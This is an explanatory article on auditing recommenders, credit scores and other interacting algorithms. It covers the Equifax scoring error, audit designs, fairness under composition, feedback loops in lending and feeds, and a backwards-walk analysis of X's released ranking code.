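# Auditing Recommenders, Credit Scores and Other Opaque Algorithms That Interact

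## Recommenders, credit scores and the idea of an audit

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithmic system's behaviour or effects against a stated question or standard. Regulators, academics, journalists and companies use audits to find out whether a system discriminates, misleads people or breaks a rule, often without reading its code. Most people encounter both recommenders, which select and order posts, videos or products for each user, and credit scores, which summarise a person's borrowing history as a number. Each is one part of a chain of models, rules, datasets and services, usually with several owners, so an auditor who tests one component may learn little about the feed or loan refusal that a person eventually receives.

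### From payment record to loan refusal

In January 2022 Nydia Jenkins, of Jacksonville, Florida, was preapproved for a car loan at an estimated $350 a month. In early April a dealer, Arlington Toyota, turned the loan down. According to the *Jenkins v. Equifax Complaint* (2022), the refusal letter gave a credit score from Equifax that was wrong by 130 points, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Jenkins then borrowed through a "buy now" dealership at $252 every two weeks, or about $546 a month.

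Equifax is a credit bureau, a firm that collects records of people's borrowing and payments and sells reports or scores to lenders. Jenkins's story is a plaintiff's allegation, but the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later confirmed the fault behind it. In its *Consent Order* (2025), the CFPB found that a coding error had led Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring server. NCLC (2025), a US consumer-law group, reports that the error distorted the scores of hundreds of thousands of people. Equifax accepted a $15 million penalty, which also covered its handling of disputes, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

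Most consumer credit decisions in the United States follow the same steps. Banks, card issuers and debt collectors report each customer's balances and late payments to credit bureaus. A bureau matches the reports to a person, keeps them in a file and summarizes the file as a set of attributes, such as the age of the oldest account. A scoring formula, often owned by another company such as FICO, turns the attributes into a score. The lender enters the score into its own model or set of rules, along with information such as income and loan size, and approves or refuses the application. If the lender approves it, a pricing rule sets the interest rate, which is usually higher for people with lower scores.

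The Equifax error began in the attributes used to calculate the score, and its effect depended on which lender received the score. At one big bank, 18% of applicants during the three weeks of the fault had wrong scores, by 8 points on average, according to press reports that Jenkins's lawyers quote. At a large auto lender the share was about 10%, but several thousand of those scores moved by 25 points or more. If the threshold is 660, an 8-point drop makes an applicant at 665 lose the loan but doesn't affect an applicant at 740.

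### From upload to feed

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) defines recommenders as algorithms that suggest items or provide solutions based on users' preferences or requests. The definition covers TikTok and Amazon, but also Google Maps and ChatGPT. Designs differ, but a large social media feed is typically built in four stages.

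Retrieval comes first. Out of millions of posts, fast and rough methods pick some hundreds or thousands of candidates, for instance recent posts from accounts that the user follows. A slower ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, hide it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

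Here $a$ runs over the possible actions and $w_a$ is the weight of each. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A post with a 25% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.26 and ranks lower, even though the user is far more likely to press like. The platform therefore sets much of its policy through the weights. Platforms seldom publish them, though X has released part of its code.

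Filtering removes duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and anything a moderation system has marked as forbidden. Some platforms filter before ranking as well. Mixing then places advertisements and suggested accounts among the remaining posts. Advertisers' bidding software often competes for the advertising slots, and uploaders shape their posts to rank well.

In 2012, a YouTube viewer who watched a video about politics could get a thumbnail of a woman's cleavage as the next suggestion. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) explain how in *Auditing Algorithms*. Uploaders could mark a video as a "response" to another, which presumably made YouTube's recommender more likely to suggest it to people who had just watched the original. YouTube shared advertising revenue with many uploaders, so they wanted views of any sort. A group of women began posting videos with cleavage thumbnails as responses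 to popular topical videos. The suggestions resulted from the combination of the uploaders' labels, the recommender and the advertisers' money. No designer had intended this, and no law forbade it. Nobody had studied how widespread the effect was, and Sandvig and colleagues use it as an example of a question that one person's odd recommendation cannot settle.

### From paired testers to platform audits

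The method they proposed for such questions came from research on discrimination by people. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In its paired form, two testers who are alike in everything relevant except race ask about the same home, and the researcher compares the answers. Studies of hiring often use letters instead. The researcher writes equivalent résumés, randomly puts the name Emily or Lakisha on each, sends them to real employers and counts the replies. Letters give cleaner evidence because two testers always differ in more than one respect and may unintentionally bring about the treatment they expect. Researchers kept the designs simple enough for a judge to follow. They worked without the consent of the landlords and employers, which the profession tolerated because the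 questions were important.

Latanya Sweeney took the name test to software in 2013. Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was Black-sounding, as a set of university course slides, Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, summarises the result. A year later Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing internet platforms:

- In a code audit, the auditor obtains the algorithm's source code and reads it.
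- In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about what the platform showed them or hand over their own records (now often under the name of data donation), which leaves the platform undisturbed but makes causes hard to establish.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform many queries and stores the results.
- In a sock puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users, so the auditor can vary one characteristic at a time.
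- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans do the sock puppets' work, which in 2014 looked legally safer in the United States.

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, adds the carrier puppet, a simulated user whose actions affect the live system and may carry over to real users. For the literature review, Bandy defines an audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour. Of the 62 audits Bandy found, 25 examined search engines, 12 examined advertising systems and only 8 examined recommenders.

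The housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across a whole market, with little interest in any individual landlord. Sandvig and colleagues expected algorithm audits to target one named company instead, because a few companies dominate each online market and each has its own interface. That is reasonable for a search engine with nearly all of a country's users. But a borrower faces a market of lenders, so for borrowers it is better to ask how common discrimination is across that market.

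### Who carries out the audit

A firm can audit its own system or hire a contractor to do it, and outsiders can audit it without being asked. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four regulators, covers all three. A firm's own staff can read everything, but they answer to the managers whose product they are checking. A contractor has some distance from the firm, but the client usually chooses the question and controls access. Independent outsiders choose their own question but usually have to work without internal access, as the *Wall Street Journal* did in 2021 when it set 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok. Regulators are outsiders with legal powers. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions.

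An auditor who has the firm's cooperation, or legal power over it, can use two further methods. A governance audit covers policies, documentation and human oversight, while a technical audit covers training data, code and the objective for which developers optimised the model. DRCF also urges regulators to look at the whole "decision architecture", meaning the system together with the people and checks around it. It warns that when algorithms adapt to the responses of other algorithms or of humans, a test in an isolated environment may not reproduce what happens in use, whatever type of auditor runs it.

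### Four sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons why outsiders cannot see into such systems. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, because a model trained on large amounts of data may not work by any reasoning that a person could restate, even if everything about it were disclosed.

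Each obstacle needs its own remedy, and disclosure removes only secrecy. American Airlines once arranged its reservation system, SABRE, so that its own flights came up first, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of such systems to reveal their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did, and they made progress by running data through it.

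A fourth source of opacity is that no single organisation sees the whole chain, and this would remain true even if every firm were candid and every reader an expert. In AI supply chains, for example, one company builds a model and others adapt and deploy it. Each actor takes responsibility only for the components it controls, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *Position is Power* (2025) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limited distance that each organisation can see along the chain. Commercial confidentiality shortens that distance, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which there is no secret to disclose, because the risk comes from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appears only once somebody uses them together.

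Credit scoring had this problem long before language models. In spring 2022, a lender that received a wrong score from Equifax had no obvious reason to doubt it, because the score was in the normal range. Equifax could later count the scores that had changed, but whether a change led to a denied loan depended on thresholds that the lenders held. Jenkins had a letter with a score on it. To count the people who lost a loan because of the error, an auditor would have needed records from both Equifax and the lenders.

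### Kinds of access and two measures of fairness

What an auditor can learn therefore depends on what they have access to. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access, with intermediate levels between the first two. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, documentation, data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, however, counts source code as white-box, so it is worth checking how an audit report defines the term.

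An auditor with black-box access to Equifax's scoring server could have detected the fault by submitting a file whose correct score was known, but would not have learned the cause. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access hides which subsystems a system contains, so the auditor cannot test them separately. White-box access to the scoring formula might have revealed no error, because the code around the formula miscalculated the attributes. The server's release records, which fall under outside-the-box access, were the most likely place to find the test code.

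Many audits for discrimination end by comparing groups' selection rates, whatever access the auditor has. Selection may mean getting a loan, being invited to a job interview or being shown a housing advertisement. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the gap is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, here 45% / 60% = 0.75. US federal guidelines on hiring, in force since 1978, generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

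The two measures can give different impressions of the same practice. A lender that approves 4% of group A and 3% of group B has a gap of one percentage point and, again, a ratio of 0.75. Neither figure accounts for differences in income or repayment history between the groups, so a large gap needs to be explained before it can support an accusation. Both figures also describe only one lender. For an applicant, the outcome that matters, or salient outcome, is getting a loan from at least one lender. If five lenders each have a ratio of 0.75, the group B applicants refused by one may find credit at another, or the same people may be refused by all five, which researchers call systemic rejection.

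## How sound components produce a harmful result together

An interaction effect is an outcome that arises from how components, firms or users act on one another, and that an auditor can't see by testing each component alone. The cleavage thumbnails on YouTube were an example. An auditor should look for three causes in particular: several parties compete for the same slot, one decision counts only if another goes the same way, and a system learns from data its own decisions have shaped.

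### Competition for one slot

"Fair" needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove something about it. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar chances. For each task, such as advertising a job, a number $D(u,v)$ between 0 and 1 measures how much two people $u$ and $v$ differ in the respects that matter for that task. A decision rule that accepts them with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$ is individually fair if, for every pair,

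$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v).$$

Two people who are equally qualified for a job have $D = 0$ and must have the same chance. In practice people disagree about $D$, but Dwork and Ilvento take it as given.

Suppose a web page has one advertising slot and two advertisers want it. A job advertiser bids on each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. A grocery advertiser bids on the first with probability 0.6 and on the second with probability 0.2, because the first buys more groceries. The two advertisers bid independently, and the grocer always wins when both bid. Each advertiser is fair at its own task. But the first person sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the grocer doesn't, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For the second person, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second person is twice as likely to see the job advertisement because they buy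 fewer groceries, which has no bearing on their qualifications.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist for practically any two tasks. The theorem requires only that each task has some pair of people who differ, but not completely. Then there are decision rules for the two tasks that are fair in isolation and unfair when they compete, whatever method the platform uses to settle ties. The proof is easiest when one task always wins. Let $p$ be the winner's probability of bidding and $p'$ the loser's. The loser reaches person $u$ with probability $(1-p_u)\,p'_u$. Take two people who are equal for the losing task, so that $p'_u = p'_v = p'$. The difference between their chances is

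$$(1-p_u)\,p' - (1-p_v)\,p' = p'(p_v - p_u).$$

Fairness at the losing task requires this to be zero, but it is not zero if the loser bids at all and the winner treats the two people differently. The full proof extends the argument to pairs who differ at both tasks and to other ways of settling ties. The theorem shows only that unfair combinations exist, but Dwork and Ilvento expect them to be common because advertisers have good commercial reasons to value people differently.

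They also offer a remedy. The platform first draws one advertiser at random, regardless of who is viewing the page, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to bid. With equal odds, both people in the example now see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. However, more slots stay empty. Under open competition, the slot stayed empty only when neither advertiser bid, which happened 20% of the time for the first person and 40% for the second. With the draw, it also stays empty when the chosen advertiser declines and the other would have bid, which raises the figures to 45% and 65%. The second person also sees the job advertisement less often than before. A platform that earns money from each advertisement has little reason to adopt this remedy on its own.

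An employer could exploit the effect. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, an employer wants men for a technical job and expects more women than men to mention teamwork on their résumés. It advertises a single management post aggressively to people with teamwork skills, and that advertisement crowds out the technical one on women's screens. Each campaign would look legitimate by itself.

People also compete for slots. An employer may interview candidates in the order they apply and hire the first good one. Even if the employer holds everybody to the same standard, friends of the staff have an advantage because they tend to hear of the job first. The employer can remove that advantage by waiting until all the applications are in and shuffling them before reading them.

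### A careers advertisement on Facebook

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, report what looks like the same effect in a real market. They ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and set it to reach men and women over 18 alike. The website bid up to $0.20 per click, and later up to $0.60 in 29 mostly rich countries where the advertisement had reached too few people after a week. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times.

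| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Women's views per 100 men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 87 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 75 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 69 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 73 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 84 |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 80 |

Facebook's software favours advertisements with high predicted click rates, but women clicked on this one more often than men did, on 0.167% of views compared with 0.131%. Low interest among women therefore doesn't explain the gap in how many men and women it reached. Nor does a shortage of women on Facebook, since they made up 59% of active users worldwide. Lambrecht and Tucker then used World Bank data to check whether the software had learned local prejudice. The gap was not reliably different in countries where women have more schooling, paid work or legal equality.

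The price of reaching women is a better explanation. The bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers were about 5 cents higher for women, against an average of 45 cents, and the premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44. This may be because shops can afford to pay more to reach women. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on advertisements were more likely than men to put something in the basket. The careers site had set the same maximum bid for both sexes, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women.

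Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because they tested a single advertisement, did not randomise who saw it and could not observe the auctions. When they repeated the test in the United States, men also saw the advertisement more often on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. Men accounted for 9,595 views on Instagram and women for 1,560, but men there also clicked more, so the software's predictions about clicks may have widened the gap. Later audits of advertisement delivery run pairs of advertisements side by side to separate the two causes.

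Lambrecht and Tucker thought publishing the code would not have helped much, because an inspector would probably have found only an instruction to keep advertisers' costs down. The gap was also hard to correct. When they tried to run a separate campaign for women, Facebook rejected it because its rules forbid employment advertisements that exclude one sex.

Bidding more for all women can fail less visibly. Dwork and Ilvento imagine home-goods shops that bid heavily for new mothers. A job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement, so it raises its bids for all women and reaches equal numbers of men and women, which brings the demographic parity gap to zero. But the shops still outbid it for new mothers, so the extra views go to other women and new mothers still don't see the job. If the job advertiser has no data on who is a parent, it cannot detect the exclusion from its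 own records.

### Chains of decisions

Attending college takes both a place and the money to pay for it. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten students with equal academic records and places at the same university. Two can pay the fees themselves, five need aid to cover a quarter of them, and three need aid to cover them all. The aid office is short of money, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability, which it considers fair. The eight who need aid will attend only if they are offered it, while the other two will attend either way.

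Applying to several colleges does not remove the problem. Suppose that two equally qualified students apply to the same three colleges. Each college admits each student with probability 0.5 and gives aid to an admitted student with probability 0.4, and all the decisions are independent. (The numbers are invented.) A student with money needs one admission, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875.$$

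A student without money needs admission and aid from the same college, which has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at each, so the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 0.488.$$

An auditor who tests the three admissions offices and the three aid offices will find that each treats the two students identically. The gap of 39 percentage points exists because the aid offices ignored family wealth. An aid office that put poorer students first would narrow the gap but fail a test of equal treatment.

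Repeating a fair decision can also widen an acceptable difference between people. Suppose one student has a 0.5 chance at every college, a weaker student has a 0.1 chance, and their records justify a difference of exactly 0.4. After two independent applications each, their chances of at least one place are 0.75 and 0.19, a difference of 0.56. The difference stays above 0.4 for up to eight applications, then falls below that level as both chances approach 1. However, Dwork and Ilvento find that if the existing colleges together are fair and give everyone at least a 0.5 chance of a place, adding another fair college that accepts each applicant with a probability of at least 0.5 cannot make the system unfair.

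Borrowers with poor credit are often outside that region. They make few applications, and a long search can lower their credit score because each lender's inquiry may count against them. The calculation also assumes that lenders decide independently, but lenders that buy the same score tend to refuse the same people.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. In lending, this data is one-sided because a lender gets repayment data only from people who received a loan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes the same gap in hiring, where an algorithm learns how skilled candidates are only if they are hired.

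A lender can discover from repayment records that it has underestimated a group's risk of default, but not that it has overestimated the risk so much that it refuses the whole group. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 10%. If its model estimates 12% for a group whose true default rate is 5%, the lender makes no loans to the group and never gets the records that would reveal the error. If the model instead estimates 5% for a group whose true rate is 12%, the lender approves the applicants, and after 1,000 loans it has about 120 defaults where it expected 50. It then raises the estimate and stops lending. Had the model put the first group at 9%, the lender would have made loans and discovered the overestimate.

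An auditor who checks such a model against the lender's own records may find it very accurate, because the records contain only approved borrowers. To detect the error, the auditor needs some information about the people the lender refused. The lender could provide it by approving a small random sample of them. For 200 such loans to the first group, the model would predict 24 defaults and about 10 would occur, a difference too large to blame on chance. The lender may reasonably ask who will pay for the losses on these loans, which it would otherwise have to bear.

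The loop can also include the borrowers. *FairSense* (2025) considers a lending model that initially approves two groups at equal rates. A default lowers the borrower's credit score, so if one group defaults more often, its scores gradually fall and fewer of its members later meet the approval threshold. The lender has changed nothing, and a test on launch day would have found no gap. The speed of the decline depends partly on the threshold the lender sets and partly on how many points a default takes off a score, which the lender doesn't control.

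A recommender learns from clicks on the items it shows. If it underestimates how much people would like a video, it ranks the video too low for anyone to see, so nobody clicks and the estimate doesn't change. If it overestimates, users see the video and scroll past, and the estimate falls. What people see can also change what they like. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, points out that a news recommender might raise engagement by making readers' preferences more predictable. Its predictions would then look accurate in the click data partly because it had changed those preferences.

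Matias and Wright (2022) describe two cases in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*. In 2014, Reddit users clicked on stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence and upvoted them, so the ranking system showed them to more people, who also clicked. In Chicago, predictive policing software produced a list that gave priority to people who had more contact with the police. Officers acted on the list, and the software counted each new encounter as further contact.

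An auditor can compare what two groups receive from an adaptive system on a given day, though the result may not hold a month later. Matias and Wright therefore go too far when they argue that nobody can test such systems for bias because they work like a mirror and not like an impartial judge. Their warning that remedies can backfire is more convincing. In 2012 Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders, and the people promoting it adapted and became more popular. Algorithms can also adapt to each other with no user in between, as sellers' pricing software does.

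### The lending trap

*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) shows that a second lender may not break the loop. It may charge more to the people whom the first lender wrongly refuses and leave the error uncorrected. The paper starts from evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the United States are concentrated at high-cost lenders even when their credit records are good.

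Their model has a mainstream bank with a low interest rate, a subprime lender with a higher one, and two groups of borrowers who are equally profitable on average. The mainstream bank overestimates how much returns vary in the minority group. It must also obey a value-at-risk limit, which caps the probability of a loss beyond a certain size.

A simplified example with a single loan and invented numbers shows how a mainstream bank can keep refusing loans that fall within its risk limit. Returns on a loan to a member of the minority group are normally distributed, with an average of $400 and a standard deviation of $600. The bank may take at most a 5% risk of losing more than $800. The true risk is 2.3%, so it should lend. But it believes the standard deviation is $780, which would make the risk 6.2%, so it refuses. A subprime lender holds the same belief but charges a premium of 25%. In the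 model, this raises the average return to $500 and lowers the lender's estimate of the risk to 4.8%, so it lends. Each lender sees repayments only on its own loans, so the mainstream bank never revises its estimate of the standard deviation.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this situation can last indefinitely, with no lender or borrower able to gain by acting differently. They also prove that a temporary subsidy or guarantee ends it. In the example, support of $83 per loan is enough at first to bring the bank within its limit. The bank starts to lend, its estimate moves towards $600, and it needs no more support once the estimate is below about $730. Competition then eliminates the subprime premium.

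The model proves that such a trap is possible but doesn't estimate how many borrowers are in one. It also assumes that repayment data stay with the lender that made the loan. When subprime lenders report to credit bureaus, a mainstream bank could learn from those records, and the trap should weaken. An auditor who suspects a trap should therefore find out which outside repayment records the bank uses.

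Curmei's thesis reaches a more hopeful result about services that compete for users. If people move towards whichever service works best for them, and each service retrains on the users it has, the only stable outcome is a market divided among specialised services. Curmei argues that this eases the usual worry about neglected groups. However, the result assumes that users can switch freely, and a borrower cannot switch to a bank that refuses the application.

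### Errors in both directions

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately, without understanding the whole system, is not enough to judge the system either favorably or unfavorably. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to steps that seem purely technical, such as filling in missing values before the data reaches a model.

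Even a perfect impact ratio can be falsely reassuring. Suppose every member of group B has a 75% chance of approval at each of two lenders, while half of group A has a 100% chance at both and the other half has a 50% chance at both. Both groups average 75%, so each lender has an impact ratio of 1. If everyone applies to both lenders and the decisions are independent, 93.75% of group B get at least one loan, but only 87.5% of group A do.

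False alarms are just as easy to construct. Suppose one lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another does the reverse. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.8. Yet people in either group who apply to both lenders have a 76% chance of getting at least one loan, assuming that each lender's approval rate applies equally to everyone in a group and that the two decisions are independent. If the loans also cost the same, neither group is worse off than the other. A regulator might still have a case against each lender, since legal duties usually fall on individual firms.

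Measuring only the end of the chain can also miss disparities, as it did in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the auditors examined each stage, they found that the ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and that there were pay gaps within 15 of 20 sectors. They traced these disparities to the combination of the vacancies on offer, the keywords that analysts chose, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' own choices. The overall figures counted all jobs equally, although a part-time job is a poor result for someone who wanted full-time work. An auditor should therefore agree with the people affected on which outcome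 matters before testing, measure that outcome across the whole chain, and use component tests to find the source of any gap.

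## Trace a decision back through its components

Before testing anything, an auditor should work out which components could have caused the suspected harm and what else might explain it. Suppose residents of one district complain that they can't get car loans. The auditor can scope the question in five steps:

1. Name the affected people and the outcome that matters to them. Here they are adults in the district who applied for a car loan in the past year, and the salient outcome is a loan from at least one lender.
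2. List the components and their owners. These include the dealers' application software, the credit bureaus' files, the scoring formula and each lender's approval rules.
3. Mark which outputs feed which inputs. Besides the usual chain from bureau to score to lender, there is a loop here, because lenders report repayments back to the bureaus.
4. Write down the rival explanations of the harm.
5. Choose comparisons for which those explanations predict different results.

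A low approval rate in the district fits at least four explanations, so measuring the rate more precisely won't tell them apart. Other comparisons can:

| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau files on residents contain more errors | Check samples of files from several districts against borrowers' own statements | More errors in this district |
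| Dealers send residents' applications to fewer lenders | Count the lenders that received each application | Fewer lenders per resident |
| Lenders' rules penalise the address | Run the same application through the rules with two addresses | Fewer approvals with this district's address |
| Residents have lower incomes or weaker repayment records | Compare people with the same income and record across districts | The gap mostly disappears |

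Several of these can be true at once. If the gap disappears among people with the same repayment record, the lenders may be treating everyone alike, but the records may still be wrong.

Drawing the system makes the connections between its components easier to check. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends data flow diagrams, in which circles stand for processes, rectangles for people and organisations, and arrows for the data that passes between them. Dotted arrows show who helps to shape a process without sending it data, such as a YouTuber's interview guests. Developers often build and evaluate each tool separately, so an auditor may be the first person to draw the whole system.

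### From a vague risk to a testable scenario

The suspected harm is often much vaguer than a refused loan. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that sets duties for online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess "systemic risks" such as damage to users' mental well-being. Such risks are too broad to test, so *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) breaks them into scenarios by asking who is affected, what characterises them, what harm they suffer, how the platform is involved and what the wider impact is. In one scenario, TikTok's "For You" recommender shows too many videos about self-harm to a user in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis, which might worsen a mental health crisis among young adults.

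One risk can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to test. Meßmer and Degeling sort them into high and normal priority by how many people they affect, whether the harm is reversible, whether a remedy exists and what the platform already does about it. They don't multiply probability by severity, as many risk assessments do, because they think nobody can estimate such probabilities objectively.

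Meßmer and Degeling then compare possible measurements by what each can detect and how difficult it is. An auditor could collect TikTok's search results for self-harm terms over 30 days. This would show roughly how much such material exists, but not whether the recommender promotes it. Sock puppets that pause on videos about depression could show how quickly the feed adapts, but little about harm to real people. A survey of 1,000 users could uncover that harm, although the respondents wouldn't know why they had received a particular video. They suggest that the search results and the survey together might be enough. However, this combination would not settle the recommender's role, because both could give the same results if distressed users had searched for the videos themselves.

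Polarisation has a similar pair of rival explanations. In the "filter bubble" theory, algorithms push people towards increasingly uniform content, while in the "echo chamber" theory, people polarise because they prefer like-minded company. To test for a filter bubble, an auditor has to hold users' choices constant.

### Decision provenance

A diagram shows what could have affected a decision, but the auditor needs records to find out what actually affected the decision about one person. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose that organisations record the inputs to each decision, the decision itself and its later effects, across all the systems involved. For each transfer of data, the record could include the sender and recipient, how they processed the data, how they had configured the system and what their staff did.

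Each organisation sees only part of the chain, so a faulty sensor can disrupt a distant system long after the bad reading without anyone connecting the two. The Equifax fault spread in much the same way. If every score had carried the version number of the code that calculated its attributes, each lender could have searched its decisions for the faulty version and reconsidered those applications.

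Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect such records. With disclosed provenance, developers build the logging into an application, so the log is precise but omits whatever they didn't anticipate. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform logs data flows from outside the application. This misses less but produces enormous logs and covers only that operating system or platform. Neither method captures why a loan officer overrode a score, so someone has to record the reason.

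The records also have to be trustworthy, and the firms keeping them may be liable for what the records reveal. But Singh and colleagues point out that good records can also clear a firm of blame. An auditor can check one firm's records against those of a firm it exchanges data with, for instance by comparing the scores a bureau sold with the scores a lender received.

Decision provenance was a proposal and not a working system. Without provenance records, an auditor has to reconstruct the pipeline from whatever the firm has released.

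### Walking backwards through X's code

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommender's code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, used the 2025 version to find out how much an outsider can learn from such a release. That version has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. X acknowledges in its notes to the code that it left out the top-level build file, so an auditor can't simply assemble the system and run it. Reading every line would take a very long time and still not reveal the settings that X stores elsewhere.

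Bekavac and Mayer therefore start at the finished timeline and work back towards its sources. Their "backwards walk" has five steps:

1. From the platform's public statements, list the components that it describes as live or recently changed.
2. Start in the code that assembles the timeline and follow the connections to each listed component.
3. Check reachability, which means keeping only the components that the live pipeline actually calls.
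4. Trace every signal that a component uses until its source turns up in the code or the trail ends at an outside service, a missing module or a setting stored elsewhere.
5. Give each component an inspectability class and record every missing dependency as a "dead end".

The researchers used X's public statements only to decide where to look, and they based every finding about the code on the code itself. They used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references across files, then verified the results themselves.

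The reachability check prevented a serious mistake. The 2025 update left three old pipelines in the repository, though the For You feed no longer uses them. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 code never defines, which makes the parameters look like secret settings. They include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the check might have accused X of suppressing its competitors, based on code that nothing in the release runs. All 36 parameters have ordinary definitions in the July 2023 version.

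The four inspectability classes describe how much of a component an auditor can examine:

- Class I, fully inspectable: the release contains both the logic and the values. One example is the formula that turns an account's raw reputation $r$, calculated from who follows whom, into a score of $130 + 5.21 \ln r$, rounded and limited to the range 0–100. Anyone can work out that a raw value of 0.001 becomes 94, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them.
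- Class II, parameter-dependent: the logic is in the release, but X sets the values elsewhere. The code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, unless X overrides that default.
- Class III, interface only: the auditor can see the code call a component and what comes back, but not how the component works. The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts are in this class.
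- Class IV, opaque: the release contains only a name. X keeps an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances of retrieval, but neither the table nor the criteria are public.

### One reply on its way to the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing how the system handles a reply from a user with a paid blue checkmark when the viewer doesn't follow that user. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each timeline. The reply comes through a service that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II), and several sources query outside indexes (Class III).

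Filters then drop the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. An auditor can read these rules in full (Class I). Next, the system attaches the author's checkmark status to the reply, along with an estimate of how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from outside services (Class III).

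A ranking model called Navi predicts the probabilities of 15 actions, such as liking or replying. The model is Class III. The weighted sum of these probabilities is the base score, but X sets the weights elsewhere (Class II). The code then applies one factor of 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and another because the post is a reply:

$$0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$$

With a base score of 0.40, the reply ends up with 0.225 and ranks below a followed account's original post that scored 0.23. To tie, the reply would need a base score about 1.78 times that of the original post. Both factors are defaults, however. If X used 0.9 for each, the reply would keep 81% of its base score.

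The reply doesn't necessarily lose 44% of its audience either. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the same point about an earlier version of the algorithm in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He explained that doubling a post's score may increase its reach by more or less than a factor of two, depending on the user and the post.

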